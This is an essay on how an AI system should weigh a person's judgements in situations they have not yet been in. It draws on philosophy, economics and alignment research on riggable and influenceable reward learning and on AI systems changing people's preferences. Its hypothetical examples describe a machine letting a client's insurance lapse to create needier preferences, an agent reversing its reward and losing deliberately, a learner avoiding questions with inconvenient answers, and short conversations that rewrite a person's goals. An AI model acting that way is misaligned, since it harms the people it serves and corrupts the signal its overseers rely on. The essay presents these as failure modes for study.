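Even the restricted principle applies only to someone who *fully* knows what they would prefer, and Hare set a high standard for this. Unless I feel the preference as strongly as the person in the situation does, he wrote, "I have not fully represented his situation to myself."

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) contains the best-known argument that people often can't meet such a standard. Some experiences teach us things we couldn't learn without having them. Paul's central example is having a first child. A person who has never been a parent can't know what it will be like, so they can't work out by imagining it how much they would value it. Becoming a parent may also change the values by which they would judge it. Paul concludes that we can't make such choices rationally in the usual way, by picturing how each life would be for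 us and picking the better one. She suggests that we could instead choose according to whether we want to discover who we would become.

If Paul is right about poverty as well as parenthood, X cannot have the knowledge that Conditional Reflection requires. The principle might then be true but useless in distant situations, which are the ones where Armstrong needs help.

Pettigrew's reply is to treat the value of the experience as one more thing that the person is uncertain about. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that parenthood would be worth 10 to them and a 40% chance that it would be worth −5. Its expected value is then

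$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-5) = 4,$$

and they can compare this with the value of staying childless. They can get the probabilities from other people. Pettigrew writes that he has struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child, and that he has seen some of his friends come to value time with a new child above time with friends. Paul objects that a choice based on how things turned out for others is not authentic, because the chooser has left out their own point of view. This is a reasonable complaint about how to choose a life. It's less of a problem for someone who only wants a good estimate of what they would prefer.

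In *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice* (2017), Krister Bykvist and Orri Stefánsson deny that not knowing what an experience is like makes a person unable to evaluate it. This seems right, at least for extreme cases, since people who have never been trapped in a burning house can still know that it would be bad.

These replies support rational choice more than they support Hare. They show how X could know *that* a poor X would want to spend, perhaps from surveys of people who had lost their money. Hare's argument from suffering was about a more vivid kind of knowledge, in which we can't represent the pain properly without wanting it to stop. It gives no reason to think that reading a survey has the same effect. So if "full knowledge" means the vivid kind, X probably can't get it, and if it means the kind found in surveys, Hare's argument doesn't show that X must want anything as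 a result. X may still have a good reason to act on the survey, because X cares how things would go for them in poverty. That is Elstein's ground for deference, and it leaves X free to care about other things as well.

### Bykvist's marriage case

The principle has a different problem when the judgement depends on what the person chooses. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes someone who is wondering whether to marry. If they marry, they will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage, find that theirs falls short, and prefer to be unmarried. If they stay single, they will keep more relaxed standards and prefer to be married. Bykvist gives numbers for a case of this type, in which positive numbers mean that the person favours a life and negative numbers that they disfavour it. With marriage as the first life, they are:

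| | Attitude to being married | Attitude to being unmarried |
|---|---|---|
| If they marry | −2 | 0 |
| If they stay unmarried | 8 | 6 |

Conditional Reflection does not help here. It requires the person to have a preference now for being unmarried in the case where they marry, and for being married in the case where they don't. Whatever they do, they will go against the preference it requires for that case.

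Learning what they would want later might change what some people want now. Bykvist supposes that many people favour being married only if they would still favour it once married. He calls such an attitude *conditional on its own persistence*. People with this attitude will lose interest in marriage if they learn that they would stop favouring it. But someone who believes that matrimony is sacred may favour it regardless. Bykvist thinks that ideals characteristically do not depend on their own persistence. For example, he wants to be honest and healthy in the future even if he becomes dishonest and lazy and no longer wants to be either.

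Bykvist's own solution is to compare the two numbers on the diagonal of the table. The person would disfavour marriage while married (−2) and favour single life while single (6), so single life is better for them, although they would spend it wishing they were married. The other two numbers don't count because, he thinks, a person's view of a life from outside it makes no difference to its value for them. His earlier *Prudence for Changing Selves* makes the same claim about what a person prudentially ought to do.

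One argument for ignoring how a person would rate a life while leading a different one uses the example of someone choosing between two lives. This person would rate both lives at −20 while leading the first, and both at 20 while leading the second. Each life's ratings add up to zero, yet the person would detest the first life while living it and love the second.

Under the diagonal rule, a life can be worse for someone even if they would prefer it whichever life they led. Suppose a person in life A would rate A at 0 and B at −2, and in life B would rate A at 8 and B at 6. They prefer A in both lives. But they would be indifferent to A while living it and would favour B while living it, so Bykvist says that B is better for them. He proves that we can't hold both that a life is good for someone just when they favour it while leading it and that a life is better for someone if they would prefer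 it whichever life they led. He gives up the second claim. Pettigrew has a similar case about a novelist whose standards would rise above her own book if she wrote it, but his general approach is to give some weight to the values of each of a person's different selves.

Under Bykvist's diagonal rule, the rich X's opinion of a life of poverty has no bearing on how good that life would be for them, because they are not living it. But the rule can also conflict with what a poor X would want. It compares how much X would favour life as a poor saver, while being one, with how much X would favour life as a poor spender, while being one. A poor X with £1,000 might be desperate to spend it, but be more content a year later if they had kept it. In that case the rule recommends saving, against X's in-situation judgement.

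The rule is also a theory of well-being, but people want things besides their own well-being. X can want the money saved for the children without thinking that this would make poverty any better for X. Bykvist's argument gives no reason to leave that wish out of a synthesis of everything X wants.

### Attitudes to other times of one's life

Bykvist later applied the diagonal rule to attitudes that change over time, and Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, argues against it. She starts with Thomas Nagel's example of a person who favours adventure when young and quiet when old, and gets each when they want it. She assumes that the young self rates the adventurous period 10 and the later, quiet period −5, while the old self rates them −3 and 7.

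The diagonal rule scores the two periods at 10 and 7. Moreno thinks there are two separate questions here, and that the rule answers neither. One is how well off the person is *during* a period, which depends on everything they care about at that time, including other periods. Adding along the rows gives 10 − 5 = 5 for youth and −3 + 7 = 4 for old age. The other is how good a period is *for* the person, given all the attitudes they ever have to it. Adding down the columns gives 10 − 3 = 7 for youth and −5 + 7 = 2 for old age. Both methods give a total of 9 for the whole life.

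Moreno explains the appeal of the diagonal rule by distinguishing two kinds of attitude. A young person who loves grapes, but knows they will dislike them in old age, probably doesn't care whether their older self has any. Their apparent favourable attitude to grapes in old age probably means only that they would enjoy some now. This attitude is merely *counterfactual*, and the diagonal rule is right to leave it out. But a young person can also care now about what their older self will do, and Moreno says it is arbitrary to exclude that attitude just because it is about another time.

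In X's case, the taste for saving while rich is like the liking for grapes, and a poor X can ignore it. X's present wish about poverty, however, is about what happens in poverty, and on Moreno's view it counts even though X is rich when they have it. Her argument assumes that both periods occur. People normally do grow older, but X may die rich, and then nothing will ever satisfy or frustrate the wish. So her objection to Bykvist is stronger for a person's actual future than for lives they will never lead. Even for the actual future, the disagreement is partly about what such wishes affect. Moreno reports that Bykvist concedes that attitudes to other times may matter to the value of a life as a whole, though not to a person's well-being at any one time.

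### When the judgement has a claim

Much depends on why the person would judge differently in the situation. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, distinguish preferences that change because we learn something about the world from those that change fundamentally, without new information about something we already want. Suppose X, if poor, would want to spend because they had found out how cold an unheated flat gets and how the cold affects a child's chest. X already cares about the child, so they have strong reason to adopt this judgement now, before the money is gone. If poverty would instead make X indifferent to the child's future without teaching them anything, knowing about the change gives X much less reason to want what they would want when poor.

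X should also adopt some judgements that reflect no special knowledge. Suppose X would come to prefer cheap lager to wine if they were poor. That preference reflects no discovery about lager, but it concerns only X's own enjoyment in that life, and X presumably has no ideal about what they drink when poor. Elstein's presumption therefore applies in full, and X would need a positive reason to want the poor X to have wine.

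The presumption is weaker against a present wish that doesn't depend on the person continuing to have it. X's concern for their own interests gives them some reason to want the poor X to have what the poor X would ask for, but it doesn't cancel what X wants for the children.

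## How the judgement depends on the route into the situation

What a poor X would ask for depends on how X became poor. In the invented figures, the strength of the preference for consumption ranges from 6 after a medical bankruptcy to 1 after a bad investment, and the phrase "if X were poor" doesn't specify which value to use.

Giving the three routes equal shares produced an average of −4, but equal shares were only a convenience. Suppose that if X does become poor, there is a 10% chance that illness is the cause, a 20% chance that drink is, and a 70% chance that an investment is. The average is then

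$$0.1 \times (-6) + 0.2 \times (-5) + 0.7 \times (-1) = -2.3.$$

Simply adding X's present wish of +3 gives −1 with equal shares and +0.7 with these shares. By this method, X should spend in the first case and save in the second, although X's preferences on each route are the same in both.

Describing the routes in more detail only produces more answers, since a bankruptcy after two years of illness may leave X with different preferences from one that follows a single accident. Conditional Reflection doesn't help either, because it would give X a matching preference for every route and no way to merge them.

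Often nobody has to merge the preferences X would have after different routes into poverty. If X becomes poor, it will happen in one particular way, and a machine can look at X's preferences then. The machine needs an average only for decisions it must make beforehand, such as whether to lock X's money in a trust, and an insurer could supply rough odds for each route. By itself, route dependence therefore looks like ordinary uncertainty. It becomes much more serious if poverty shapes X's preferences in ways we distrust, or if the machine can affect which route X takes.

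### Wanting only what one can get

If X could no longer save anything, X might stop caring about saving. The social theorist Jon Elster examined such preferences in *Sour Grapes* (reissued in 2016), using La Fontaine's fable of a starving fox who cannot reach ripe grapes and declares them too green. Elster calls a preference *adaptive* if it comes from adjusting to what is possible in this way.

Elster is criticizing utilitarianism, so far as it judges a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, the fox loses nothing if we keep him from the grapes, because he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he is convinced he can't have them, so Elster argues that his preferences can hardly justify keeping the grapes from him.

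The fox also differs from a Buddhist who gives up a desire on purpose. According to a preface to the later edition of *Sour Grapes*, Elster thinks the fox's desires change through a blind causal mechanism working "behind his back". The preface adds that if preferences adapted without limit, anything we did would satisfy them, so we couldn't decide what to do by aiming to satisfy them.

Martha Nussbaum (2001) applies the idea to politics in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*. She defends a list of central human capabilities that includes things many women over the ages have not wanted for themselves. She keeps them on the list because she thinks some existing preferences are bad bases for social policy. To limit the paternalism, she makes the *capability* to do these things the political goal and leaves people free not to do them. She concedes that this only partly avoids the problem,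 because the kind of choice she values involves more critical reasoning than many people use.

A machine could follow Nussbaum's approach by keeping a free savings account open for the poor X and letting X decide whether to pay anything in. This is a good policy where it's available, but it is less helpful if the machine has to decide whether to spend X's last £100 on heating.

It can also be hard to tell whether a preference is adaptive. A poor X may prefer consumption to saving because saving is out of reach, as the grapes were for the fox, or because X needs the money to heat a cold flat. One could test the fox by giving him a ladder and seeing whether he still thought the grapes were sour. Nobody can run this test on a hypothetical X, but a machine could study people who came into money after years of poverty and see whether they started saving again.

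Even a clearly adaptive preference can be good for the person who has it. Suppose a runner injures a knee, takes up coaching because they can no longer run, and comes to love it. The preference for coaching is adaptive, but satisfying it benefits the coach by any ordinary measure, and it would be perverse to discount it because of its origin. *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018) argues more generally that if such preferences are a problem, it is not because they are adaptive.

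The runner's later love of coaching doesn't show that the injury was good for the runner. Someone choosing on the runner's behalf before the accident could foresee this love and still have good reason to prevent the injury. Similarly, a machine that first deals with X when X is already poor should take most of X's preferences at face value, but a machine that can affect whether and how X becomes poor can't use the preferences its choice will produce to justify that choice.

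One could ask the person whether, on reflection, they approve of their new preference. This would probably separate the contented coach from someone who is merely resigned. But the person answers after the change, and whatever changed the preference may also have changed the standards they judge it by.

### When the machine can choose the route

Suppose X's income is falling and X will almost certainly be poor within a few years. A machine manages X's money and insurance. Its designers want it to respect the judgement X makes in poverty, so they give it points for satisfying whatever preference X has once poor, in proportion to the strength of that preference.

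After a medical bankruptcy, the machine earns 6 by supplying consumption. After a bad investment it earns only 1. The machine therefore has a reason to let X's health insurance lapse. If this raised the chance of bankruptcy from 10% to 60%, and lowered the chance of a bad investment from 70% to 20%, the expected score would rise from 2.3 to

$$0.6 \times 6 + 0.2 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 1 = 4.8.$$

The bankrupt X wants consumption so strongly because X is desperate. The machine gets more reward for relieving a greater need and loses none for creating that need. It also isn't limited to the three routes, and would do even better with a fourth that left X with a preference of strength 20.

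The designers could subtract points for making X ill. Any penalty above 5 would work here, but they can only penalise a route they have thought of. They could instead ignore the strength of preferences and award one point for each preference the machine satisfies. The machine would then gain nothing from making X desperate, but it would gain from giving X preferences that are easy to satisfy, like those of Elster's fox.

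An AI may be able to change people's goals without doing anything that looks harmful. Almost everyone would see nothing wrong with a pleasant ten-minute conversation with somebody they disagree with, but most people think it is bad to brainwash people into perfect obedience. Armstrong (2017), in *New circumstances, new values?*, worries about a ten-minute conversation that is pleasant but also brainwashes the person. No human can rewrite most people's goals in that time, but he thinks an AI may well be able to. People have fallen in love in less time, and nobody knows how hard it would be to change their goals this way.

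People's words and actions suggest that they approve of such conversations. It's hard to tell how much of this approval depends on their expecting to end the conversation with roughly the goals they had when it began. The approval seems to be a partial preference with this expectation as an unspoken background condition. A machine that learned the preference without the condition could conclude that it was free to talk X into any set of goals.

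The case also weakens a safeguard in the elicitation step. Armstrong keeps one-step hypotheticals short so that they don't change the person, but a capable enough questioner might change someone with a short question.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give this problem a mathematical form. They consider a machine that learns its reward function and pursues it at the same time. A *history* is the record of everything the machine has done and observed, and a *learning process* $\rho$ assigns probabilities to reward functions on the basis of a complete history $h$. The value of a policy $\pi$ is

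$$V(\pi) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R(h).$$

The history appears twice in the inner sum, where it determines both how much reward the machine gets under a given reward function and how likely that reward function is. A machine can therefore raise its score by improving its results or by increasing the probability of reward functions that score those results higher.

Their main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a reward function. Banking is the easier goal, so it pays 10 and medicine pays 1. What goes wrong depends on what the child knows about the parents:

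- If the parents agree, but the child doesn't know on which career, asking either of them reveals a fact that was already settled. This process is *uninfluenceable*: the reward function depends only on the environment, and the child's actions can only help to discover it.
- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the career by choosing the parent. This process is *riggable*.
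- If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, each parent offers the same even chance of either career. The child cannot push the expected result in either direction, so the process is *unriggable*. It is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the career depends on whom the child asks.

Formally, let $e_\rho(h)$ be the average of the reward functions that $\rho$ allows after history $h$, weighted by their probabilities. A process is unriggable if, from any point onwards, the expected value of $e_\rho(h)$ is the same for every policy. It is uninfluenceable if there is some rule $\eta$, which assigns probabilities to reward functions given the environment $\mu$, such that

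$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenceable, as it is when the four combinations are equally likely. Armstrong and colleagues prove that if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function. The construction can be artificial. For the child whose parents both say "banker", it produces a reward function of one and a half times the banker's minus half the doctor's, which matches neither career.

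Being unriggable isn't enough to make a process safe, either. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether a machine will play chess as white or black. The machine is normally rewarded if its own side wins, but before the toss it can choose to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. Either way, the chance that the reward goes with a white win is one half, so the process is unriggable. But it's much easier to lose at chess on purpose than to win, so the machine reverses the reward and then loses.

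A riggable process can even lead someone to choose an option that is worse by every standard being considered. Suppose that asking the mother lowers the child's score by 1 point whichever career is right. Asking her is then worth 9 by the banker's standard and 0 by the doctor's, whereas asking the father is worth 10 and 1. Asking the father is better by both standards, but the child asks the mother, because she will say "banker" and the child will score 9, while the father will say "doctor" and the child will score 1. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never does this, and that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy do it.

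X's machine has a riggable process. Suppose illness takes 3 points off the score by every standard X might hold. The machine still scores 6 − 3 = 3 for a medical bankruptcy and only 1 for one caused by a bad investment, so it would make X ill even though no version of X would want that.

### Asking what would have happened anyway

As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues propose basing the reward function on a counterfactual. They imagine telling a machine to maximise whatever reward somebody will write in an envelope an hour from now. The machine can then write the reward itself. If it is instead told to maximise the reward that somebody *would* have written if the machine had stayed off, writing its own message won't change what the envelope would have contained.

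In general, the designers choose a default policy, and the machine pursues the reward function that the learning process would have produced under that policy. This makes any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea in a small gridworld, where the money is one step north of the start, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. The default policy is to walk to the mother, so the counterfactual learner pursues the career she would name. Armstrong and colleagues also judged the ordinary learner by that goal.

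| What the machine knows | What the ordinary learner does | Its true reward | Counterfactual learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Avoids both parents and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
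| The parents agree, but it doesn't know on what | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the second row, the ordinary learner can already predict that either parent would say "doctor". But until it asks, it counts the two careers as equally likely, so it credits itself with half the value of the money. By its own calculation, it gets 4.9. A machine working for X could gain similarly by never asking X questions whose answers it expected to be inconvenient.

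For X, the natural default is that the machine does nothing. With the odds above, the target would then average −2.3, and letting the insurance lapse would not change it. The machine would therefore have no reason to prefer one route because of the judgement it leads to.

The counterfactual is less helpful for situations that only the machine could bring about. If uploaded minds would not exist without it, the default history contains no judgement by an uploaded X, and the machine has to look elsewhere for one. Armstrong and colleagues mention two other limits. A process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers have to work out a great deal in advance, when they are most likely to make mistakes they would later want to fix. The designers also have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent", which raises the symbol grounding problem again.

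### When the machine changes the person

An uninfluenceable process stops a machine from changing its target, but the machine can still change the person while pursuing that target. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using a model in which the machine can affect the person's evaluations.

The usual model of a reinforcement learner, a Markov decision process, has states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues add a *cognitive state* $\theta$, which covers everything that affects how the person evaluates things, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the probability

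$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

describes how an action $a_t$ changes both the world $s$ and the person. A problem is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob currently rates this at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he rates it at +100. If each moment is scored by Bob's rating at the time, the system's running total is −100, then 0, then 100, so converting him gives a positive total from the third step onwards.

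Any reason for trusting one Bob over the other has to come from outside the model, though most readers will want to side with the original Bob. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can describe influence that seems desirable, for example if the conspiracy theories are replaced with exercise that Bob hates at first and later enjoys.

Following a person's initial preferences can also go badly. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. Once he is a poet he hates it, scored as −10 per step. A system that follows his initial preferences will urge him to become a poet and keep him at it indefinitely. The system can't rig its target, because the target is fixed, but it still changes Derek's preferences and leaves him miserable.

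Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Often rewards influence, as with Bob |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to everything before | Ignores earlier objections, so Bob's conversion pays at once |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in old preferences, and still changes Derek |
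| Natural shifts | The ones the person would have had without the system | Gives up on improving them, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, if their preferences evolve as they would have anyway | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Less capable, and some influence works in one step |
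| Privileged reward | One that the designer has chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Every one the person could reach | Often permits only inaction |

The natural-shifts objective is close to the counterfactual remedy, since both rely on what the person would have wanted without the system. It also fails for Derek. He would go on wanting to be a poet if left alone, so the objective gives the system the same reason to make him one.

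Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD. "UD" stands for *unambiguous desirability*, which requires a policy to be at least as good as doing nothing according to every reachable reward function. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it can't improve according to one reward function without making it worse according to another. In X's case, the test rules out putting money aside for a poor X, which all three poor Xs would oppose, and spending it, which the rich X would oppose. Finding X a cheaper flat would pass, because it leaves more money for either purpose.

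This test is attractive, but it gives a veto to every reachable version of X, including any that only a malicious machine would create. If a ten-minute conversation could turn X into someone who hated cheap flats, the cheaper flat would fail the test. A more capable machine can bring about more states of mind, so the test would forbid more as the machine improved. Excluding states that seem illegitimate would avoid this, but it would require the judgement the test was meant to make unnecessary.

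Carroll and colleagues find that each of the eight objectives either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. The result covers only these objectives in toy problems, so it doesn't rule out a better one. But they assume the designer has complete knowledge of the person's reward functions and how they change, so measuring preferences better would not remove the difficulty.

Limiting how far ahead a system plans doesn't reliably help. A short horizon rules out slow forms of influence and can remove the incentive for those that lower reward at first, as it does with Bob. For problems with two reward functions and no way back to the first, Carroll and colleagues prove that a system maximising real-time reward will bring about the change once its horizon is long enough, provided the person's long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could be without it. But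 a short horizon can also encourage influence. Clickbait gets a click today and loses the reader's trust later, so a system that plans one step ahead will use it and one that plans further ahead may not. For X, a short horizon might prevent a slow bankruptcy, but not a ten-minute conversation.

Similar incentives may already affect deployed systems. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning to maximise clicks come closest to real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. They compare the usual training of language models on human feedback to final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it, when flattery or a confident tone may already have influenced them. They admit that these comparisons depend on simplifications. Clickbait and flattering chatbots are consistent with the account, but we can't infer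 from them how much anyone's preferences have changed.

The model's reward functions also don't rate the change from one state of mind to another, so the model can express a preference about being influenced only indirectly, through the results. This omission matters a great deal to X, who could accept that a bankrupt X would want to spend and still object to a machine that caused the bankruptcy. This objection is a meta-preference, and it would protect X more than a list of penalties would because it applies to every route, including ones nobody has thought of. The machine would still have to recognise when it was the cause, which means comparing what it does with some idea of doing nothing. If the machine already runs X's finances, it isn't obvious what doing nothing would be.

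*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that it becomes unclear what it means to align a machine with a person once the person's preferences change. It proposes aligning a general assistant with standards for a good assistant that the people affected agree on, instead of with anyone's preferences. Any plausible standards would forbid an assistant to let X's insurance lapse in order to have a needier client, and we wouldn't first have to decide which X has the genuine preference. The standards would give less guidance about X's last £100, because even a good human assistant might not know what to do with it.

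## How accurately people and their predictors foresee the judgement

To respect what X would want in poverty, a machine first has to predict it. The easiest way is to ask X today. The machine could also ask people who know X well, or build a model of X from what X has said and done. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have measured how wrong such predictions are, though mostly in situations much more familiar than the ones that worry Armstrong.

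### Projection bias

X predicted that they would save, when in fact they would spend. The economists Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003) give a simple model of errors like this one in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*. They argue that people usually know which way their tastes will change but underestimate how much. Diners who order at the start of a meal know that they will be less hungry by the end, but still order too much. People who have never smoked know that cigarettes are addictive, but underestimate how strong the addiction would be. This tendency is called *projection bias* because people project some of their present tastes onto the future.

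Let $u(c,s)$ be the utility that a person gets from $c$ in state $s$. Here $c$ can be any experience, such as eating a snack or being on dialysis, and $s$ covers whatever affects the person's tastes, such as hunger, addiction or how used to dialysis they are. Someone who is now in state $s'$ and tries to predict this utility will arrive at

$$\tilde u(c,s \mid s') = (1-a)\,u(c,s) + a\,u(c,s'),$$

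where $a$ is between 0 and 1. If $a = 0$, the prediction is correct. If $a = 1$, the person expects to have exactly the tastes they have now, like the apple eater in *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction* who will be bored with apples tomorrow and doesn't see it coming. The formula doesn't describe how anyone thinks, since a person who could plug in the true $u(c,s)$ would have no need to guess it. It only says where the guess ends up.

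In the invented figures for X, the average in-situation judgement was −4 and the taste for saving while rich was +6. With $a = 0.5$, X's forecast is

$$0.5 \times (-4) + 0.5 \times 6 = +1.$$

X correctly expects poverty to make saving much less attractive, and predicts a drop from 6 to 1. The real drop is to −4, so the forecast has the wrong sign. With these figures, the sign is wrong whenever $a$ is above 0.4.

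X would also underestimate how much the route into poverty matters, forecasting judgements that differ by at most 2.5 points when the true ones differ by up to 5. X would forecast 0 after a medical bankruptcy (the true judgement is −6), +0.5 after alcoholism (−5) and +2.5 after a bad investment (−1).

A biased forecast can still be useful to someone who knows the bias. Rearranging the formula gives

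$$u(c,s) = \frac{\tilde u(c,s \mid s') - a\,u(c,s')}{1-a} = \frac{1 - 0.5 \times 6}{0.5} = -4,$$

so a learner that knows $a$ and X's present taste can recover the in-situation judgement exactly. X's bank statements are helpful here, because they measure the taste for saving while rich, which is what the learner has to subtract.

The learner can get the sign right with only a rough value of $a$. Given a forecast of +1 and a present taste of +6, the corrected figure is negative for any $a$ above one sixth. Its size is much less certain, at about −2.3 if $a$ is 0.4 and −6.5 if $a$ is 0.6. The correction also magnifies other mistakes. Misreading X's forecast by 1 point puts the result out by 2 points when $a$ is 0.5 and by 10 points when $a$ is 0.9. At $a = 1$ the forecast contains no information about poverty.

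The correction works only on a forecast. Suppose X hears the question as one about their present wish and answers +3. The learner would then calculate $(3 - 3)/0.5 = 0$ and conclude that a poor X wouldn't care either way. So the learner has to find out whether the answer is a forecast or a present wish before correcting it.

### Measuring the bias

One might think that a learner could find $a$ only by waiting until X was poor and comparing the outcome with the forecast. If the formula is right, there is a way to do it without any poverty. The learner can ask X the same question at two times when X's present tastes differ. Suppose that in a good month X has a taste for saving of +6 and forecasts +1, and in a tight month X has a taste of +2 and forecasts −1. The poverty in question is the same both times, so only X's present taste can explain the difference:

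$$a = \frac{1 - (-1)}{6 - 2} = 0.5.$$

Armstrong's one-step hypotheticals already range over perhaps a week, so some of this variation should be available. But the estimate is sensitive to small changes in the forecasts. If the gap between the two forecasts were 1 point instead of 2, $a$ would be 0.25, and the corrected judgement would be about −0.7 instead of −4.

Loewenstein and colleagues find the sharpest evidence in a study by Read and van Leeuwen (1998), who asked office workers to choose a snack to receive a week later. Some would receive it late in the afternoon, when they could expect to be hungry, and others just after lunch. The researchers also varied whether people were hungry when they chose. The healthy snacks were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones included crisps and chocolate bars. The table shows how many chose an unhealthy snack.

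| | Will be hungry next week | Will have just eaten |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry when choosing** | 78% | 42% |
| **Just eaten when choosing** | 56% | 26% |

If people's true tastes are the ones they show when their present and future hunger match, then 78% of hungry people and 26% of full people want something unhealthy, a difference of 52 points. Among full people choosing for a hungry afternoon, 56% picked something unhealthy. That is 22 points short of 78%, which corresponds to an $a$ of about 0.42. Hungry people choosing for after lunch were 16 points short of the 52-point change, or an $a$ of about 0.31. These figures are rough because the share of a group that picks a chocolate bar doesn't measure anyone's utility.

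Everyone in the study had been hungry thousands of times, so inexperience alone can't explain projection bias. There is no obvious reason to expect the bias to be smaller for situations a person has never been in.

An experiment with coffee mugs by Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein (2000) gave similar numbers. People tend to value an object more once they own it, and those who had been given a mug wanted \$6.37 for it on average, while those without one would pay only \$1.85. Each group then estimated the other's price, with a reward for accuracy. The owners guessed that buyers would pay \$3.93, and the buyers guessed that owners would ask \$4.39. Both groups knew that owners would name the higher price, but they underestimated the difference by a little under half, so $a$ is about 0.45.

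The mug owners were predicting other people, who might have had different tastes. Loewenstein and Adler (1995) had people predict their own selling prices. They showed participants a mug, told them to imagine owning it, and asked what they would sell it for. Later they gave participants the mug and asked again. The real selling prices were significantly higher than the predicted ones. Owning a mug is a very small change in circumstances, and people still couldn't fully imagine its effect on them.

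Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, tested for projection bias outside the laboratory with about two million orders of cold-weather clothing and equipment. A person who orders a coat on a freezing day may overestimate how much they will want it, and then send it back. Without projection bias, cold weather on the day of the order shouldn't make a return more likely. Conlin and colleagues estimate that a 30°F drop in the order-day temperature raises the probability of a return by 3.95 percent. The effect is small, but fitting a simple model to the same orders gives an $a$ of about 0.5.

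These customers may have been wrong about the weather and not about their tastes, perhaps thinking that one freezing day meant a hard winter. Loewenstein and colleagues remark that their model would change little if people misjudged how their state would change instead of how the state would affect them. The distinction matters more for a value-learning method, which can correct X's beliefs about a poor person's income much more easily than X's beliefs about how they would react to it.

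The values of $a$ from snacks, mugs and coats all lie between about 0.3 and 0.5. Loewenstein and colleagues warn against using one value for all kinds of state, because that would imply that a person who isn't thirsty and has never taken cocaine is equally bad at imagining thirst and addiction. For the same reason, we can't assume that a value from a mug experiment holds for poverty.

The formula can also fail altogether, though noise is the only exception Loewenstein and colleagues know of. People seem to expect to get used to a noise, but they tend to become more irritated by it. Suppose someone rates a new noise at −2, expects to rate it at −1 next year, and ends up rating it at −5. The formula fits these ratings only if $a$ is 4/3, which is outside its range. A learner that assumed projection bias would correct this person's forecast in the wrong direction.

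Projection bias also affects decisions that are hard to reverse. Loewenstein and colleagues show that people with several chances to buy durable goods tend to buy too many, because they buy on the day they want them most and can't easily undo the purchase. Similarly, if X can lock a savings account against a future, poor X on any day but can't unlock it, X will probably lock it on an unusually thrifty day. A machine that asks X about the lock every morning would do better to use the average answer than to act on the first yes, which would reflect X's most extreme mood.

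### Forecasts about illness and other large changes

A separate body of research on *affective forecasting*, the prediction of one's own future feelings, deals with changes closer in scale to becoming poor. In one study that Loewenstein and colleagues review, people who were not patients predicted that life on dialysis would have a quality of 0.39, on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health. Dialysis patients rated their own lives at 0.56.

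That study compared two groups, who may have differed in other ways. Studies that follow the same people avoid this problem. Jepson, Loewenstein and Ubel (2001) asked people waiting for a kidney transplant to predict their quality of life a year later, with and without the operation. A year on, reported quality of life was lower than predicted among those who had received a kidney and higher than predicted among those who hadn't. Researchers found the same pattern in people taking HIV tests. In another comparison of two groups, assistant professors expected the decision on a permanent post to affect their happiness more than former assistant professors reported it had.

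People overestimate the effect of a large change on their happiness because they underestimate how much their tastes will change as they get used to it. A dialysis patient becomes accustomed to dialysis, but a healthy person imagining it judges as somebody who is not. Loewenstein and colleagues open their paper with a passage in which Adam Smith says that avarice leads people to exaggerate the difference between poverty and riches. X could easily expect to be more miserable in poverty than they would be, and also fail to see how much poverty would change what they wanted.

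Researchers disagree about how much of this gap is real. Patients may use the scale differently, so that 0.56 means something worse to them than to a healthy person. But when Baron and colleagues made the scales more precise, the gap grew. People may also exaggerate the importance of whatever they are attending to, and a question about dialysis makes them attend to dialysis. Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson (2003) tried many ways of getting healthy people to think about the rest of a patient's life too, but this made them lower their estimates of patients' quality of life, which widened the gap. Getting people to think more carefully about adaptation, however, sometimes brought their predictions closer to what patients report.

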